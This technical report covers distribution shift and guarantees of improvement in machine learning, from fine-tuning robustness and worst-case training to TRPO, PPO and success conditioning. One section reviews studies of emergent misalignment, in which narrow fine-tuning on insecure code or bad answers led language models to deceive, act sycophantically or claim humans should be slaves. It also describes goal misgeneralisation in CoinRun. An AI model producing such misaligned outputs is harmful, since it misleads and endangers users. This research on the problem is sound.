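| Fine-tuned | 86.2 | 76.8 | 57.9 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Average of their weights | 86.8 | 79.5 | 64.7 | 79.9 | 76.9 |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 9.6 points on ImageNet and by 6.3 points on the test set most like it, but lowered average accuracy over the five shifts by 4.8 points. ImageNet accuracy was also a poor guide to accuracy under shift. In tests with a smaller CLIP model, two step sizes gave ImageNet accuracies within 0.3 points of each other, but accuracies under shift up to 8 points apart.

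The remedy in the last row averages each parameter's values before and after fine-tuning. If fine-tuning changes only the last layer, this is the same as averaging the two models' scores for each class. The original model tends to be more confident on shifted images and the fine-tuned one on ImageNet, so the averaged scores often favor the prediction of the more reliable model. When all layers change, averaging could in principle produce a useless network, as it does for two networks trained from separate random starts. It works here because accuracy stays high along the straight path between the two sets of parameters, but Wortsman and colleagues leave open why it does. Weighting the two models equally came close to the best result in most of their experiments, all on image classification.

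*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) offers an explanation for why fine-tuning can lower accuracy on shifted data. Fine-tuning changes the network's internal features for the kinds of input in the new training data, while the features for other inputs change less. The last layer adapts to the changed features, so it fits the others poorly. Under large shifts, training only the last layer can therefore give better results than training the whole network. Training the last layer first and then the whole network distorts the features less, because the last layer already fits when the features start to change. In the paper's experiments, this improved accuracy both with and without a shift.

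### Emergent misalignment

Training a language model on a narrow task can change its behaviour on unrelated topics. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026; first reported in 2025) fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, and it then gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming, including claims that humans should be slaves. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

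*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that the original training set contained 6,000 examples. The model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions, and 6 per cent of the time on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. The broad misalignment largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course, so the code alone can't be the cause.

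Later work confirmed the effect but found that it varied widely between models. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open models on insecure code and compared them with copies trained on secure code. Two of the 12, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became more misaligned with both random seeds. Three others did so with only one seed.

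They also tested models at intervals during fine-tuning. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, the model had learned 93 per cent of the coding task by step 8 of 40 and showed no significant misalignment, but its behaviour on unrelated prompts then deteriorated sharply. Across the seven affected runs, models had learned an average of 93 per cent of the task by the last checkpoint before misalignment became significant. Stopping early therefore looks like an easy remedy, but choosing when to stop requires tests outside the training task. A significance test can also miss a small increase in misalignment. Given adversarial prompts, one of the models whose training was stopped early behaved much like the fully trained version.

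Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, 2026) tried different learning schedules to find models that fitted the narrow data equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong examples. This is compatible with the success of early stopping, because a model whose training stops early can have most of the skill while its training loss is still higher than it would be after full training.

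Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, made a broader comparison in November 2026, with eight open models and 13 fine-tuning datasets. They measured eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, and excluded test prompts on the same subject as the training data. Their score for each behaviour is

(rate after fine-tuning − rate before) / (1 − rate before),

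so a rise from 0.50 to 0.75 counts as 0.5. Averaged over behaviours and datasets, the score ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Models fine-tuned on the same prompts with good answers had scores near zero, so the bad answers caused the change.

Some of the differences between models may have other causes. Ministral also lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may be mistakes. The fine-tuning method left large parts of Qwen3.8's unusual architecture unchanged, which may explain its near-zero score. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run.

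Schreiber and Goldstein found more misalignment in larger models, whereas Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation with size. The choice of training data may explain much of this difference. Domingues and colleagues tested no model above 70 billion parameters, and their models gave almost no misaligned answers to the original eight questions after training on insecure code. Other datasets had much stronger effects. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), for example, fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent.

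A good result on one set of questions unrelated to the training doesn't rule out harm on another. The models trained on insecure code scored 0.00 on the original eight questions, but their discrimination score rose by 0.18. Models trained on misaligned answers to mathematics problems also scored 0.00 on those eight questions, but their deception score rose by 0.31.

Researchers don't agree on why such narrow training spreads. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* traces it to a small set of directions in the network's internal activations that exist before fine-tuning and are shared by four unrelated domains. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning cut the misalignment rate from 27.7 per cent to zero, and adding them to the original model raised it to as much as 45.4 per cent. This is good evidence that the directions matter in the model tested. But in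 *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that other proposed internal signs of misalignment didn't consistently match behaviour during training. They also found that misalignment and its reversal depended heavily on superficial features of the data. Earlier studies had reported that a little training on good examples quickly restores good behaviour, but this effect largely disappeared when Rao, Gong and colleagues controlled for answer length.

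### Skills without the intended goal

In reinforcement learning, an agent can keep its skills in a new environment but use them for the wrong goal, a failure known as goal misgeneralisation. The standard example is CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved it, agents still jumped over obstacles competently, but often ran to the end and ignored the coin.

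In the training levels, running to the end and seeking the coin produce the same return, so a proof that every update raises this return gives no reason to expect the agent to seek the coin rather than run to the end. Varying the coin's position during training does give a reason, because an agent that always runs to the end then misses some of the rewards.

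## Does training for the worst case secure improvement under shift?

A gain on one distribution can disappear on another, so developers may want to train for several distributions at once. In distributionally robust training, they choose a set of distributions that the model might meet, called the uncertainty set. As Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, define the objective, training then minimises over models the

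worst-case loss = largest expected loss on any distribution Q in the set.

### Computing the worst case

A set usually contains infinitely many distributions, but for many sets there is a shortcut. Suppose that no case may become more than 1/α times as likely as it is under the training distribution P. The worst distribution then puts all its weight on the share α of cases with the highest losses. The average loss on these cases is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), and it also equals

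smallest value, over all numbers c, of c + (1/α) × (average on P of max(loss − c, 0)).

For any c, the expected loss on Q is c plus the average of (loss − c) on Q. Replacing negative values of (loss − c) with zero can't lower that average, and the new average on Q is at most 1/α times the corresponding average on P. The expression is therefore an upper bound for every c, and it is exact when c separates the worst share α from the rest.

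Suppose ten patients have losses of 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1, which average 0.24. With α = 0.2, the worst case is the average of the two largest, 0.8. The formula gives the same result at c = 0.5, because 0.5 + 5 × (0.1 + 0.5)/10 = 0.8. At c = 0.2 it gives 0.9, which is a valid bound but not the smallest. This second form, called the dual, replaces a search over distributions with a search over one number, c, which gradient descent can adjust together with the model's parameters.

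Other sets allow different shifts:

| Set | Permitted shifts | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Capped weights (CVaR) | No case more than 1/α times as likely | Average of the worst share α |
| KL divergence | KL(Q‖P) at most δ | Average with weights proportional to exp(loss/γ), where δ determines γ |
| Chi-squared divergence | Average on P of (Q/P − 1)² at most δ | For small δ, mean + √δ × standard deviation of the loss |
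| Wasserstein distance | Cases move by an average distance of at most r | At most mean + r × greatest rise in loss per unit of distance |
| Named groups | Any mixture of the groups | Loss of the worst group |

For the ten patients, a chi-squared set with δ = 0.25 gives a worst case of 0.24 + 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.40. The first three sets only change how common existing cases are, but a Wasserstein set can also include new inputs close to the old ones, such as slightly darker photographs. With named groups, the proportions of the groups can change completely, but the cases within each group stay the same. The worst mixture is always a single group, because an average can't exceed the largest value in it.

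### What a lower worst case guarantees

If training reduces the worst-case loss to b, the expected loss is at most b on every distribution in the set, but it may still have risen on some of them. Suppose that training raises a model's loss on group A from 0.10 to 0.25 and lowers its loss on group B from 0.40 to 0.30. The worst-case loss falls from 0.40 to 0.30. If B makes up a share s of the cases, the average loss changes from 0.10 + 0.30s to 0.25 + 0.05s, so the new model is worse on average whenever B's share is below 60 per cent. With equal shares, the average loss rises from 0.25 to 0.275.

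The surrogate argument doesn't guarantee improvement on every distribution in the set. The worst-case loss is at least as high as the loss on each distribution, but at the current model it equals the loss only on the worst one. So if training lowers the worst-case loss to b, improvement is guaranteed only where the old loss was above b, which here means mixtures with more than two thirds from group B.

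To ensure that no group loses, training needs a further constraint for each group g:

new model's loss on g ≤ old model's loss on g.

Mixtures of the groups are then safe too. A solution always exists because the old model meets the constraints, but the worst case may improve less. If the only other candidate has losses of 0.10 and 0.36, the constraints rule out the model with losses of 0.25 and 0.30, and the worst-case loss is 0.36 instead of 0.30.

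Checking the constraints requires test data from every group. Suppose each group's test passes a harmful change at most 5 per cent of the time. A model that harms any group must pass that group's test to be accepted, so the risk of accepting it is at most 5 per cent however many groups there are. But good models become harder to approve as the number of groups grows. If ten independent tests each detect a real gain 90 per cent of the time, a model that improves all ten groups passes every test only about 35 per cent of the time.

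### When robust training returns the ordinary classifier

For classification, a large set of distributions can make robust training pointless. In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proved this for sets defined by KL, chi-squared and similar divergences. As long as the worst-case error rate is below 1, it ranks models in the same order as their ordinary error rate.

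For example, the worst distribution in the capped set gives all errors the same extra weight, because each has a loss of 1. The worst-case error rate therefore depends only on the number of errors, regardless of which patients they affect. With α = 0.2, an ordinary error rate of 0.06 becomes a worst-case rate of 0.30, and 0.04 becomes 0.20.

The outcome is similar for the smoother losses used in training, such as cross-entropy. Hu and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and a fully flexible model, robust training can again arrive at the best classifier for the training distribution. With limited data, robust training amounts to ordinary training with a steeper loss, which makes the model more sensitive to outliers.

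To fix this, they let the distribution change only in the proportions of known groups. They tested this with linear classifiers and a KL set. The table gives error rates in per cent for two of their eight datasets, where the groups are the classes.

| Training | Letters: ordinary error | Letters: worst case over class proportions | Satellite images: ordinary error | Satellite images: worst case |
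|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14.3 | 36.6 | 25.2 | 39.5 |
| Robust to reweighting of single cases | 15.2 | 34.7 | 30.8 | 47.9 |
| Robust to reweighting of classes | 19.3 | 22.5 | 32.2 | 39.6 |

The group-based method lowered worst-case error on the letters by 14 points but raised ordinary error by 5. On the satellite images, it raised ordinary error by 7 points without lowering worst-case error.

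### Large networks need regularisation

A large neural network can fit every training example, which brings its training loss close to zero in every group. No trade-off between groups remains, so minimising the worst group's training loss is no different from minimising the average. Sagawa and colleagues showed this with CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The task was to recognise blond hair, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images showed blond men. The table gives percentage accuracy on the worst group of test images.

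| Training of the network | Ordinary | Group-robust |
|---|---|---|
| Until it fits the training data | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| With a strong penalty on large parameters | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| Stopped early | 25.0 | 88.3 |

Regularisation prevents a perfect fit, so training has to trade accuracy on some groups for accuracy on others. Ordinary training then gives up accuracy on the rare group, while group-robust training preserves it. Group-robust training lowered average accuracy by 2 to 3 points compared with ordinary training under the same regularisation.

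Models still generalise worse on small groups. In another task, recognising waterbirds and landbirds against misleading backgrounds, the smallest group had 56 training images. Even with the strong penalty, accuracy on this group was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training, compared with 1 point for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant they tuned. This raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6 to 90.5 per cent but lowered average accuracy from 96.6 to 93.7 per cent.

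Their algorithm alternates between updating the model and shifting weight towards groups with high losses. For convex losses, they prove that the worst-case loss approaches its minimum at a rate of 1/√T after T steps. The guarantee applies to the average of the parameters over all steps, so the worst-case loss can rise from one step to the next even in the convex case.

### Benchmarks that ordinary training was hard to beat

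Around 2020, two large comparisons tested whether such methods help when a model is applied to data from an entirely new source. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, objected that earlier comparisons each used their own datasets, networks and tuning. They built a common test bed, DomainBed, and trained 45,900 networks on seven collections of images, each time holding out one domain, such as sketches or cartoons. Ordinary training on the pooled data reached an average accuracy of 67.0 per cent, group-robust training 65.5, and the best of the nine methods 67.2.

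Group-robust training fell short mostly on one dataset, DomainNet, where it scored 33.7 per cent against 41.2 for ordinary training. When the researchers chose settings without access to the test domain, no method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average.

*WILDS* (2020) used ten datasets with shifts from real applications, such as new hospitals and new wildlife cameras. Group-robust training beat ordinary training on only one of them, CivilComments, where the task is to detect toxic online comments. The groups there are defined by the identities that comments mention, and accuracy on the worst group rose from 56.0 to 70.0 per cent. On the wildlife cameras, the score fell from 31.0 to 23.9.

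The definition of the set accounts for much of this pattern. All the CivilComments groups occur in training, so the test distribution is in the set. The distribution of images from a new camera is not a mixture of the distributions from old cameras, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

Ordinary training has remained a strong competitor. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) cites a 2025 result in which ERM++, a better-tuned version of ordinary training, outperformed all recent specialised methods on DomainBed. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks on data that combine, for example, video and sound. They call the gains from eight specialised methods marginal, but while the best method beat ordinary training by only 1 point in sentiment analysis, it did so by 8 points in diagnosing motor faults.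 Choosing a method in advance is difficult, since one that led on a set of kitchen videos came last on the motors, below ordinary training. These methods mostly try to learn features that work across domains, so the results provide little evidence about worst-case training itself.

### Results for language models

Post-training of language models often mixes sources such as mathematics and general instructions, which makes the sources natural groups. Zang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training*, estimate the current loss on each source from recent batches and add a bonus for sources not sampled lately, because those estimates are out of date. The next batch comes from the source with the highest total. Results for models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, in per cent, were:

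| Training task | Lowest accuracy, uniform sampling | Lowest accuracy, worst-case sampling | Change in average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating examples, Qwen2.5-7B | 27.15 | 28.52 | −1.47 |
| Imitating examples, Llama3.1-8B | 22.07 | 24.22 | −0.69 |
| Learning preferences, Qwen2.5-3B | 76.76 | 79.33 | +1.06 |
| Learning preferences, Llama3.2-3B | 73.79 | 77.42 | +0.82 |
| Reinforcement learning on puzzles, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.89 | 21.81 | −0.24 |
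| Reinforcement learning on common sense, GLM4-9B | 77.91 | 84.88 | +3.66 |

The lowest accuracy rose in all six settings, while the average fell in three. The first row is a real case of the two-group problem. That setting had only two tests, so the averages imply that the higher score fell from 51.6 to 47.3 per cent while the lower one rose by 1.4 points.

The source with the highest loss also kept changing, on average 41 times per 1,000 steps when models imitated examples. Zang and colleagues prove that the average gap to the best possible worst-case loss shrinks as T^(−1/4) over T steps, apart from logarithmic factors. Halving this bound takes about 16 times as many steps. The proof assumes convex losses, which excludes neural networks, and the worst-case loss can still rise at individual steps.

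Groups can also depend on the model. In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) grouped mathematics problems by how often the model currently solved them, and gave more weight to groups with high training losses. For Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, the chance of solving a test problem in at least one of eight attempts was 5 to 7 percentage points higher than with standard reinforcement learning.

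This is good evidence for the training method, but not for a worst-case guarantee. Problems change groups as the model improves, so the worst group's loss isn't measured on a fixed set of problems. The test scores are averages over benchmarks. The comparison uses each run's best checkpoint, so it doesn't show whether performance kept improving.

Gains in worst-group accuracy are harder to measure than gains in average accuracy. In *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, Marchenko and Somov (2026) studied software that searches for better prompts while the model stays fixed. On CivilComments, the best of 36 prompts raised worst-group accuracy by 1.9 points. But picking the best of 36 noisy results would show an average gain of 2.7 points even if no prompt were better than the original.

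The opposite error also occurred. In a test with six languages, one prompt raised accuracy on Amharic, initially the worst language, by 6.1 points. German then became the worst, so the worst-group score rose by only 2.4 points. Across the experiments, four prompts significantly improved the initially worst group, but none of these gains carried over to either of two other language models. Two of the prompts made at least one of those models significantly worse.

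### Choosing the set

Training against a larger set of distributions covers more shifts, but it can make the model worse on likely distributions to protect against unlikely ones. Zhang, Menon and colleagues (2020), in *Coping with Label Shift via Distributionally Robust Optimisation*, describe an image classifier with an average error rate of about 24 per cent but a rate of about 80 per cent on some of its 1,000 classes. If the set allows any class proportions, the worst case is data drawn entirely from the model's worst class. If each class is limited to a share of at most 1/k, the worst case is an equal mix of the k worst classes. Zhang and colleagues instead allow only proportions within a chosen KL divergence of those in the training data.

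A group whose loss can't fall can also let other groups get worse. If noisy labels keep group B's loss at 0.40 or above, group A's loss can rise from 0.10 to 0.40 without changing the worst case. *WILDS* reports a possible example in police stops in New York, where the task was to predict whether a stopped pedestrian had a weapon. Models trained only on the groups with the worst results did no better on them, which suggests that those groups' data are noisier. One remedy is to train a specialist model on each group alone and subtract its loss from that group's loss. In Zang and colleagues' comparison, a method of this kind reached a lowest accuracy of 80.25 per cent on the preference task with Qwen2.5-3B, slightly above the 79.33 per cent of their own method, but it required training an extra model for every source.

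Using finer groups strengthens the guarantee but leaves less data for each group. When Marchenko and Somov randomly divided the same test examples into ten groups instead of treating them as one, the number of significant gains among 22 prompts fell from 17 to none, although the model's answers were the same.

Some shifts need a different kind of set. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) specifies how parts of the distribution may change and by how much, instead of limiting a general distance between distributions. In reinforcement learning, the set can consist of perturbed versions of the agent's environment.

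If the set doesn't contain the real shifted distribution, the worst-case bound b doesn't apply. For a loss between 0 and 1, the expected loss can then exceed b by up to the total variation distance between the shifted distribution and the nearest distribution in the set.

Robust training can even select the wrong model. In the chest-tube example, if the groups are the two hospitals, it selects the model that relies on the tube over the one that relies on the lung, because the tube model's worst error rate is 10 per cent and the lung model's is 15 per cent. If untreated patients form a third group, the tube model's worst error rate rises to 50 per cent, and robust training selects the lung model.

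## When does a change of policy raise the expected return?

Most of the shifts considered so far came from outside the training procedure, but in reinforcement learning every policy update causes a shift. The data that make an update look good come from states the old policy visited, but the new policy has to act in the states it visits itself.

For example, a robot might start in a hallway, where turning right earns a reward of 0.5 and ends the episode. Turning left leads to a storeroom, where moving carefully earns 0.6 and moving carelessly earns nothing. The current policy turns left 10 per cent of the time and is always careful in the storeroom, so its return is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.51. A new policy always turns left but is careless half the time in the storeroom, where the robot has collected little data, so its return is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30.

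### The performance difference identity

The value of a state is the expected return from there on under the current policy. The advantage of an action is how much that expected return changes if the agent takes the action once and then follows the current policy. In the hallway, turning left has an advantage of 0.60 − 0.51 = 0.09, and turning right has an advantage of −0.01. In the storeroom, acting carelessly has an advantage of −0.60.

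An identity from Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, expresses the gain from any change of policy through these advantages. With discount factor γ,

return of new policy − return of old policy = sum over steps t of γᵗ × (average advantage at step t).

The advantages are computed under the old policy but averaged over the states and actions of the new one. To prove the formula, let V be the value under the old policy. The advantage at each step is the average of reward + γV(next state) − V(present state). Adding up these terms with their discounts cancels every value except that of the starting state, which leaves the new policy's return minus the old one's. For the robot, without discounting, the sum is 0.09 + 0.5 × (−0.60) = −0.21, which equals 0.30 − 0.51.

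If the new policy has an average advantage of at least zero in every state, the return can't fall, however large the change. Exact policy iteration, which switches to the best action in every state, relies on this. The guarantee can fail when the values are estimated. Kakade and Langford quote a bound under which value errors of up to e can lower the return by up to 2γe/(1 − γ). If e is 1 per cent of the range of possible returns, the bound allows a loss of 18 per cent of that range at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.99 the bound is larger than the whole range, so it doesn't rule out any loss.

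### Smaller steps

An algorithm can't use the identity directly, because the states a new policy will reach are unknown until that policy runs. The usual surrogate therefore averages over the old policy's states. The robot's old policy enters the storeroom only 10 per cent of the time, so the surrogate predicts a gain of 0.09 + 0.1 × (−0.30) = 0.06, but the return falls by 0.21.

Conservative policy iteration, the algorithm that Kakade and Langford propose, moves only part of the way. In each state, it follows the target policy with probability α and the old policy otherwise. For the robot this gives:

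| α | Gain predicted by the surrogate | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.006 | 0.0033 |
| 0.2 | 0.012 | 0.0012 |
| 0.3 | 0.018 | −0.0063 |
| 1 | 0.060 | −0.2100 |

The predicted gain is 0.06α and the true gain is 0.06α − 0.27α². The error grows with the square of α because a larger α makes the robot both more careless in the storeroom and more likely to go there. A small enough step therefore improves the policy whenever the predicted gain is positive.

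Kakade and Langford also give a safe value of α. If returns are scaled to lie between 0 and the largest reward R, and A is the target policy's advantage averaged over the states the old policy visits, then α = (1 − γ)A/(4R) guarantees a gain of at least A²/(8R). With R = 1, A = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the new policy follows the target 0.025 per cent of the time, and the guaranteed gain is 0.00125.

This formula uses worst-case values for how much the two policies differ and how much the advantages vary. *Safe Policy Iteration* (Metelli, Pirotta and colleagues, 2021) uses the actual values of both, and its guarantee is never weaker. If the policies differ by a total variation distance of 0.1 on average, the target policy's advantages in different states span a range of 0.5, and γ is 0.9, the guaranteed gain is 400 times as large. The paper's algorithm reaches the best policy in a finite number of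 steps if that policy is unique, every state keeps some minimum probability, and all values are exact. With exact values, though, full steps would reach it faster, so cautious steps are useful only when values are uncertain.

### The trust-region bound

Mixtures of policies are awkward to use with neural networks. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) extended the guarantee from mixtures to any new policy. Let D be the largest total variation distance between the old and new policies' action probabilities in any state, and let ξ be the largest absolute advantage of any action.

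If the two policies run side by side with matched random draws, they choose different actions with probability at most D at each step. The chance that they have chosen different actions before step t is at most tD. The average of t under the discount weights is γ/(1 − γ), so the total variation distance between the distributions of visited states is at most γD/(1 − γ).

The old policy's average advantage is zero in every state. The new one moves at most D of the probability to other actions, so its average advantage lies between −2ξD and 2ξD. As with the limit on lost gains under distribution shift, using the wrong states costs at most this range times the distance between the state distributions. Adding up over time divides by 1 − γ, so

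gain ≥ surrogate gain − 4ξγD²/(1 − γ)².

Some versions have a 2 instead of the 4, but they measure advantages differently. Metelli and colleagues, for example, use the largest expected return of any action, with rewards between 0 and 1.

The surrogate gain itself is at most 2ξD/(1 − γ), because no state can contribute more than 2ξD. The bound can therefore certify a gain only if D is below (1 − γ)/(2γ). For ξ = 1 and D = 0.05:

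| γ | Largest possible surrogate gain | Penalty | D must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.056 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 99 | 0.0051 |
| 0.999 | 100 | 9,990 | 0.0005 |

At γ = 0.99, a shift of 5 per cent in the action probabilities is ten times too large for any guarantee, partly because the derivation is loose. The chance of separation by step t is at most 1 − (1 − D)ᵗ, which never exceeds 1, and using this expression doubles the limit on D to (1 − γ)/γ. The limit still shrinks roughly in proportion to 1 − γ as γ approaches 1.

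*Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (Achiam, 2016) replaces the largest total variation distance in any state with the average distance over the states the old policy visits, which an algorithm can estimate from samples. The penalty becomes 2γε/(1 − γ)² times this average distance, where ε is the largest absolute value of the new policy's average advantage in any state. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) gives the same bound and derives a version that uses KL divergence, because total variation distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence.

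### What TRPO and PPO keep of the proof

Schulman and colleagues first describe an algorithm that maximises the surrogate minus a penalty proportional to the largest KL divergence in any state. With exact advantages, the return never falls, by the surrogate argument from the start of the report. But the penalty would make the steps very small, so their practical algorithm, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), maximises the surrogate while keeping the average KL divergence, rather than the largest, within a limit the user chooses. It estimates everything from samples. In their experiments on simulated robots and Atari games, TRPO still tended to improve steadily.

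Achiam's bound gives TRPO a weaker guarantee. If the average KL divergence is at most δ and the surrogate doesn't fall, one exact update can lower the return by at most √(2δ) × γε/(1 − γ)². With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this limit is about 1,400ε. If rewards are between 0 and 1, returns are at most 100, so the guarantee is useful only when ε is below about 0.07.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used successor, works with the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one. Once this ratio leaves a range such as 0.8 to 1.2 in the direction that the advantage favours, moving it further doesn't increase the objective. This clipping doesn't stop the ratio from moving further, however. Even if every ratio stayed between 0.8 and 1.2, D could be 0.1, about 20 times the limit in the table for γ = 0.99.

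| Algorithm | What keeps the new policy close | Where it leaves the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative policy iteration | A mixture with a computed α | Only in estimating advantages |
| TRPO | A chosen limit on average KL divergence | Size of the limit, average in place of maximum, sampling |
| PPO | Clipped probability ratios | No enforced limit, sampling |

*Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) points out that PPO improves monotonically under idealised conditions. With finitely many states, exact advantages and a policy that can be adjusted separately in each state, maximising PPO's objective leaves no state with a negative average advantage. The identity then guarantees improvement even if D is not small. A neural network uses the same parameters in many states, so an update that helps in the hallway can do harm in the storeroom, and the guarantee no longer holds.

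### Errors from sampling

Achiam extends the bound to estimated advantages. If the estimates can be off by c, the guaranteed gain falls by a further 2cD/(1 − γ). Smaller steps don't help, because this penalty and the surrogate gain both shrink in proportion to D. When an update moves probability from one action to another, its estimated gain exceeds the possible error only if the estimated advantages of the two actions differ by more than 2c, whatever the size of the step.

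Policy gradient methods change the policy's parameters in the direction in which the return rises fastest. The descent lemma, with its directions reversed, gives them a safe step size. Suppose that the return has a curvature of at most β in absolute value, and that the estimated gradient ĝ is within a distance e of the true one. Then the return is sure to rise if

step size < (2/β)(1 − e/‖ĝ‖).

If the error in the gradient estimate is half the length of the estimate, the safe step size is half what it would be without error. If the error is as long as the estimate, no step is safe. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of episodes, so each time the gradient halves, keeping the same relative accuracy takes four times as many episodes.

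Gradients can be tiny even when the policy is poor. Kakade and Langford describe a chain of 50 states in which two of the three actions lead away from the goal. An agent that acts at random needs about 10¹⁵ steps to reach the goal, and until it does, any sensible estimate of the gradient is zero. In another of their examples, with two states, learning in the more common state made the agent stay there. The probability of the other state dropped from 0.2 to as low as 10⁻⁷, and the return stopped rising for a very long time. Monotone improvement does not prevent such plateaus. Their remedy is to start training episodes from a wide range of states, where the setting permits it.

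Checking an update directly also takes many episodes. If two policies each succeed about half the time, a difference of one percentage point in their success rates equals two standard errors only after 20,000 episodes with each policy.

### Spacing out policy changes

Small steps keep the new policy in states where the value estimates are already good. *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (Sandhu and Parr, 2026) instead improves the estimates in the states that the next policy will visit. The method keeps a target policy fixed while a separate behaviour policy collects data in rounds. After each round, the method re-estimates the value of the target policy and updates the behaviour policy. The latest behaviour policy becomes the new target only when the value estimates have settled or after a maximum number of rounds.

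Before the target policy changed, the robot's behaviour policy would begin to enter the storeroom more often, and the new data would show that carelessness there lowers the return. Sandhu and Parr observed something similar in a simulated four-room maze. Ordinary PPO overestimated the value of rarely visited areas, and its performance collapsed at around round 80. Their version of PPO first changed its target policy after 30 rounds and later found the best policy.

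On 16 Atari games, the version that waits for estimates to settle scored higher than PPO on 11. Six of those wins were significant at the 10 per cent level, and none of its losses were. Its target policy changed about twice as much per update as PPO's, measured by KL divergence, but the behaviour policy changed 30 per cent less at those moments. On simulated robots, its median score matched PPO's, and a version with a fixed waiting time did slightly worse than PPO on average.

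Sandhu and Parr also prove a guarantee in which the target policy may change by any amount, but the last two behaviour policies must be very close. The penalty is 2D/(1 − γ)³, where D is now the largest distance between those two. If γ is 0.99 and the estimated average advantage is 1, D has to be below 0.00005 to guarantee improvement, even with perfect value estimates on the training data. The experiments therefore support the method, but the theorem doesn't cover them. The same is true of older methods. Sandhu and Parr cite measurements in which TRPO and PPO kept the average KL divergence at about 0.05, and say this is at least 20 times too large to guarantee improvement.

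### Imitating successful attempts

A popular alternative involves no explicit trust region. Developers collect attempts by the current policy, discard the failures and train the policy to imitate the rest. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that this can't lower the success rate if the imitation is exact. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of an action is

new probability = old probability × Q/V,

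where Q is the chance of success after taking the action and V is the chance of success in that state before choosing. The new policy's average advantage, divided by V, then equals the variance of Q divided by V². This is never negative, so no state has a negative average advantage, and the performance difference identity rules out a loss.

Russo shows that the same quantity also equals the chi-squared divergence between the new and old policies. Imitating successes is therefore a trust-region method whose radius depends on how much the choice of action affects success. If two equally likely actions succeed 20 and 60 per cent of the time, imitating successes changes their probabilities to 25 and 75 per cent and raises the overall success rate from 40 to 50 per cent. If they succeed 49.5 and 50.5 per cent of the time, the overall rate rises only from 50 to 50.005 per cent.

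Russo left open whether repeating the procedure leads to the best policy. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, proved that it does for a broad class of problems, among the actions to which the initial policy gives some probability. The restriction is needed because the procedure can't raise a probability of zero. The procedure can also be slow, taking 230 rounds in the second example to raise the better action's probability to 99 per cent.

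With real data, imitation is imperfect. Where actions have predictable consequences, as in text generation, Russo shows that this imperfection changes the success rate by at most √(Δ/2), where Δ is the excess cross-entropy loss over a whole attempt. For this bound to guarantee that some of the 0.10 gain in the first example remains, Δ must be below 0.02. For the gain of 0.00005, Δ must be below 0.000000005.

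Whether the average return rises also depends on how success is defined. When rewards are graded, developers often count only returns above a threshold as successes. Suppose one action always returns 0.9, another returns 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, and the policy starts by choosing them equally often. Training on attempts that exceed a threshold of 0.8 raises the average return from 0.70 to 0.77. A threshold of 0.95 lowers it to 0.50, because only the risky action can exceed it. Russo avoids this problem by labelling each attempt a success with probability equal to its return, on a scale from 0 to 1. Here that raises the average to 0.76, and the guarantee applies.

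### When the environment differs

All these guarantees account for the shift that the policy causes, but they assume that actions keep the same consequences. The simulation lemma bounds the effect of a change in those consequences. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that, for every state and action, the distribution of the next state changes by at most τ in total variation distance.

Run the same policy in both environments with matched random draws. At each step, they send the agent to different states with probability at most τ, so by step t the two runs have separated with probability at most tτ. Until then, they earn the same rewards. Adding up γᵗ × tτ over all steps shows that the policy's return changes by at most γτ/(1 − γ)². In the worst case, the change hurts the new policy and helps the old one by this amount, so

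gain in changed environment ≥ gain in original environment − 2γτ/(1 − γ)².

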